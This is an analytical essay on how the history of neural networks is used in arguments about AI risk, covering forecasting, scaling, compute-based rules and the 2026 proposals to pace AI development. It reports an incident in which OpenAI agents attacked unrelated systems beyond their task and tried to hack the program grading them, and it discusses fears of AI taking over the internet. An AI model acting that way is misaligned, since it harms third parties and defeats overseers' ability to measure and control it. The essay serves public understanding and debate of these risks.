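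A broader forecast had the same weakness as the one about radiology. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines could technically do, but readers often took it as a forecast of unemployment. A decade later, the United States had more than 20 million more jobs. Employment may not keep growing over the next decade, because the machines of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

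Building AI seems to help with forecasting AI itself, though not reliably. The specialists in the 2022 tournament did better than the superforecasters on the Mathematical Olympiad question, but still gave the correct outcome less than a one in ten chance. In 2012, Krizhevsky and his co-authors correctly predicted that faster GPUs and bigger datasets would improve their results, but this was a limited prediction about a system they had spent a year adjusting. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how well networks would come to recognise images, but in forecasting the future of radiology he relied on what one former student had told him about the job.

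## How the history is used in arguments about AI risk

People on nearly every side of the debate about AI risk cite the history of neural networks. Those who want stricter rules point to AlexNet, which surprised most experts, while those who would rather wait point to the 26 years between the letter in *Nature* and AlexNet. Five arguments of this kind keep coming up, and none follows from the history alone.

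### Steady growth and stronger systems

The simplest argument is that AI has improved steadily since 2012, that it will probably keep improving for some years, and that a few more years at this rate will produce systems strong enough to be dangerous. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of this view. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he points out that in only four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He argues that political institutions react far too slowly for a technology that moves at this speed.

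But different methods produced different stretches of the line. OpenAI recently published figures on how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that this ability hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training, especially teaching models to reason. Text prediction started to improve again with GPT-5.3. If reasoning models hadn't arrived when they did, the line might have flattened in 2024.

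Supporters can reply that whenever one source of growth weakened, another has always taken over. GPUs, higher spending and reasoning models each did this, and thousands of well-paid people are looking for the next one. Even their opponents agree that the technology has been fairly predictable. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate", though they think he got the social effects wrong.

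The weakest premise is that danger is only a few years away. A trend in past progress doesn't show when AI becomes dangerous, so people have to judge that from other evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei relies on that summer's incident at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet by hijacking other people's computers. He may be right, but this is a judgement about one incident, and past progress can't confirm it.

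### Surprise as a reason for early precautions

Most computer-vision researchers did not expect a neural network to win in 2012, and most AI researchers did not expect what language models could do ten years later. If experts can miss advances that large, they could also miss a dangerous one, and waiting for proof of danger may mean waiting too long. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors therefore asked governments to prepare strict rules that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed.

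OpenAI's figures on text prediction are some of the best evidence for this argument. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports each model's log-perplexity, which is L, the error in the scaling laws, so lower is better. The table combines his figures with details from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each figure into the typical probability the model assigns to the right token, e^(−L), assuming natural logarithms.

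| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, tried on open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

An improvement of ten percentage points took models from conversation to new mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level. He also doesn't know what will appear next, and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for it.

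AI has also sometimes seemed less dangerous than people feared. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, but reported nine months later that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei now wants to slow AI down, but he thinks this made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, accepts that losing control of AI is a legitimate worry, but he said in May 2025 that Anthropic and others had "hyped up" such concerns far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

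Unreliable forecasts can justify preparing early even if they are too late as often as too early. Suppose the best guess is that a dangerous ability is ten years away, and that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. The chance that it arrives within four years is about 2%. If past surprises show that the standard deviation is six years, that chance rises to 16%. The chance that it takes more than 16 years rises by the same amount, so any precautions might have to stay in place for a long time without any visible benefit.

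This is a good argument for precautions that are light and easy to reverse, and a much weaker one for burdensome or permanent ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, suggests how to find light precautions. He accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and obstruct progress, but thinks mature research on the risks could easily take decades. He therefore wants companies to release safety commitments in rough form and keep correcting them, as they would early versions of a product. For example, a company could promise to add certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. This promise would require little of the company if the ability never appears.

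Lawfare reports that Amodei wants the search for evidence of danger from AI to be honest enough that it could also show a lack of danger.

### Slow effects and "normal technology"

Some people find it reassuring that backpropagation took 26 years after 1986 to have a large effect, and they expect today's AI to take decades to change the world too. In this form the argument is weak, because the delay was mostly due to a lack of computing power and data, which are now plentiful. Once convolutional networks worked on realistic photographs, nearly the whole field switched to them in about a year.

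Narayanan and Kapoor make a better version of the argument, which does not depend on that delay. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates the invention of new methods, the development of products, and people's adoption of those products. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factories, for example, had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity. In a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan cited estimates that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was a quarter of that share, or 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released reasoning models, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used one on any given day.

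These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and usage has grown since, but Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on usage staying low. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because laws, habits and organisations impose many of the limits. They also believe that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. They conclude that society has time to respond, and that the speed of development matters less than most people in the debate assume.

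The Hugging Face incident is a serious problem for that last claim. The agents were working on a task that OpenAI had set them, with no customers involved, and they broke into another company's systems without any business having to reorganise itself first. An attacker with a stolen or freely available model does not have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt AI either. *AI as Normal Technology* is persuasive about wages and productivity, which depend on millions of decisions by users, but much less persuasive about accidents and attacks, which may depend on a single decision. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, adds that the original paper's account of how people and AI will divide up work excludes superintelligent AI, which the paper describes as an incoherent idea. Many opponents of the paper's view are worried about superintelligent AI in particular.

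Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the incident did little damage, and that good defences protect against attacks from any source, including AI. They call this approach resilience, and in November 2026, with Rishi Bommasani, they made it the focus of a new research organisation, STABL. Kapoor and colleagues describe resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks, and making models behave well as only one of several defences. They think many AI executives and the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, which leads the critics to see slowing it down as the main way to stay safe.

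The newer essay also takes the possibility that AI will speed up AI research more seriously than the 2025 essay did. In a footnote in their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor had conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if AI learned to improve itself. They now plan to test for this regularly with long, open-ended research tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents produced. Meanwhile, AI has improved very quickly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* draws a similar lesson from ImageNet, that people can automate whatever they can measure. The worry is that AI research includes a lot of measurable work.

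Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it could count against their view, because AI will have passed a limit that they thought it shared with people.

### Scale and new ideas

Other people expect delay because they think today's methods will reach their limits. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) observed that nearly every recent advance depended on backpropagation, a three-decade-old breakthrough. It argued that progress would slow unless researchers confronted AI's serious limitations. The transformer, introduced in a paper three months earlier, also used backpropagation.

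LeCun is the most prominent supporter of this view today. He thinks that language models learn from the wrong material. In 2024 he compared the data they train on with what a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 × 10⁷ ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model of the time learned from about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly a fiftieth as much. LeCun concludes that AI needs to learn from video and other sensory data, and to predict the consequences of actions instead of the next word. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that would build such systems. People who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to reason as well as anyone else, which weakens the comparison.

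Sutskever's doubts attracted more attention, because he had done as much as anyone to promote larger networks. He told Reuters in late 2024 that the gains from scaling up text prediction had plateaued. In a podcast interview in November 2025, he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said the field was now returning to research, this time with very large computers. He was most bothered that models generalise much less well than people. They can excel on a hard test and then make a basic mistake in ordinary work.

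OpenAI's own figures partly support him. They show almost no gain in text prediction between 2023 and late 2025, which is the kind of plateau he described. But readers who thought AI as a whole had plateaued were wrong. In 2024, The Intrinsic Perspective's *AI progress has plateaued below GPT-5 level* concluded from his remark and other signs that AI was probably levelling off below the standard of human experts. Two years later, models are answering questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

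OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considers the question settled. He told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. OpenAI has given up video generation to concentrate on text models. LeCun could fairly reply that mathematics and programming are the subjects where text contains nearly everything a learner needs, and that robots still fold laundry slowly.

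Even if further progress depends on a new idea, that is a weak reason to feel safe. Large training runs take years of construction and outsiders can see them coming, but someone can have a new idea in an afternoon, and several of the best ideas in this field fit in a few lines of code. Pachocki argues that simple improvements have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI systems that search for them could produce many advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. Sutskever believes important ideas are missing, yet in 2025 he expected AI able to learn as well as people within 5 to 20 years. Hinton had earlier given the same range for AI smarter than people.

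### Two gaming cards and rules based on compute

Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards with less than a twenty-millionth of the compute in the European threshold. One argument is that if a graduate student could transform the field with so little compute, a small team might also make the next decisive advance without any regulator noticing. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued more generally in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail.

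AlexNet is a poor example, though, because its training run was among the largest of its time. The modern equivalent of Krizhevsky's two graphics cards would be a data centre, and a rule with a threshold just below the record size would have covered his run. He also depended on large investments by other people. Understanding AI argues that AlexNet would have been impossible without ImageNet and Nvidia's CUDA software, which many people doubted when Nvidia announced it.

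A small team may also struggle to recognise a decisive idea, because some of the best ideas, such as the transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale.

The argument is much stronger when applied to the years after an advance. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, which is roughly the estimate for language models up to 2023. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in 27 months and 10²⁴ in 53. By then a model with that ability would fall below both legal thresholds, although it would be no less dangerous. Rules based on compute are therefore fairly good at catching the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but bad at catching later ones.

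Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the later developers, but it would also burden a growing number of harmless ones.

### Four people from one lineage

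Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Sutskever agree about most of this history, since they did much of the work, but they disagree about what it means for the future.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done it. Researchers independently discovered backpropagation many times, which suggests that he is right. This is relevant to his share of the blame but not to how large the risk is. It also implies that one person or company achieves little by stepping back alone.

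Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about AI risk when he came to suspect that backpropagation was a better learning method than the brain's. For decades he had assumed that networks would improve as they became more like brains. Then he noticed that GPT-4 knew far more than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain has. Copies of a network can also share everything they learn by exchanging weight changes, which people can't do. If he is right, machines have an advantage over human minds that will grow as the networks get larger.

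Bengio's reaction was similar. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and he later said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He now chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. He thinks the danger comes mainly from systems with goals of their own, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that explains and predicts but does not act.

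In 2023, LeCun called the fear that AI might take over "preposterously ridiculous". The following year he wrote that before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people, researchers needed at least a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat. He does believe that machines can learn. In an interview reproduced in Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research*, he traces his career to a debate between Noam Chomsky and Jean Piaget. Reading about it as a student in the 1980s convinced him that intelligence is really about learning. He believes that today's networks can't learn what matters, and that engineers will design better ones with limits on what they can do, much as they gradually made jet engines safe.

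Sutskever believes both that AI is dangerous and that he should build it. In 2023 he helped lead an OpenAI team whose job was to find ways of controlling AI far smarter than people. That November he voted with the board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and regretted it within days. He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence.

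Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, but they disagree about AI risk, so their achievements can't settle the question. Their record is evidence that they were good at judging what neural networks could learn when most of their colleagues were not. That evidence is weaker than it seems, because we rarely hear from people whose equally unpopular views turned out to be wrong.

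AI researchers have no special standing on questions that depend more on economics and politics than on the technology, such as whether AI will cost people their jobs or whether governments will manage to control it. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan used Hinton's forecast about radiologists to argue that the people who do a job know much more than AI researchers about what AI can do in it. The same applies to LeCun's confidence that companies will build safe designs, which is partly a prediction about how companies behave under competition.

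Their interests also matter, but less than critics often suggest. LeCun and Sutskever started AI companies, and Bengio's nonprofit depends on donors who worry about AI. Hinton gave up his position at Google to speak freely, which is good evidence that he is sincere. Because all four understand the technology, outsiders can't attribute either their alarm or their calm to ignorance of it, and have to examine the reasons for each view.

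### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of the two best-known AI companies proposed limits on their own industry. Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with rivals such as China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these steps into principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would have to assess risks before training or using advanced models, and the government could block models it judged unsafe. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

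Amodei assumes that the old trend no longer holds. He writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps to build AI. There is still little public evidence for that cause, and if Anthropic has only caught up with a method that OpenAI already had, the case for urgency is weaker. Amodei thinks that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, but delaying each generation of models by 60 to 90 days would take four to six generations to add one year. Anthropic has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, but most of the extra time he wants would have to come from the other limits in his plan.

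On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each one, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first limit, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman admitted that this was not a natural position for him, since he loves technological acceleration.

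One proposal is to use perplexity as the main measure of AI progress, alongside other tests. This assumes that a single, smoothly changing number underlies progress since GPT-2, even though new abilities appear without warning. Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient method. It would therefore reflect a small team's better method, provided that the team reported its score.

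Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. Companies use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokens are longer, so that the same text contains 20% fewer of them, an equally good model has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, and its score rises from 0.80 to 1.00. On OpenAI's scale it would look slightly worse than GPT-3.5. Another weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.60, going from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error, but if it is 0.40, the same step removes only a quarter. Regulators therefore would not know whether a limit of 0.70 was strict or lenient.

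Perplexity also ignores what happens to a model after it has learned to predict text. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes models far more capable without improving their scores, and Mowshowitz thinks that perplexity therefore misses at least half of what matters. A regulator who tracked only perplexity would hardly have noticed the arrival of reasoning models. A limit on perplexity alone would leave companies free to keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

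Others object to the details. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that a low score proves a model is accurate, and that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different companies' scores can't be compared directly. Pachocki has not proposed a figure or a date for the first limit.

Sacks rejects the whole approach. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it wanted rules only large companies could afford to follow. Freedom Bunker reports that in August 2026 he called a plan for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that the delays would let China win. He assumes that warnings have gone beyond the evidence for years and that losing the race is the more certain danger. Amodei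 answers that the United States can protect its lead by restricting chip exports. Sacks's suspicion about motives also deserves an answer, but a rule can be a good idea even if a company profits from it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares some of that suspicion but reaches the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, notes that Anthropic is winning it, and asks why the industry should regulate itself at all. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban any AI too powerful for people to control.

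Mowshowitz would also go further than Amodei. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports outside evaluators and mandatory risk reports, but doubts that a law could stop an uncooperative company from writing a report that meets every requirement and reveals nothing. He adds that companies have already given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

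Narayanan reads the history differently. He objects that keeping powerful AI in a few hands makes the eventual shock more sudden, because society can't adjust to weaker versions first. Whether pacing has that effect depends on what it slows. The waiting period in Amodei's plan delays the use of a new model to build its successor, but the public could still use the model in the meantime.
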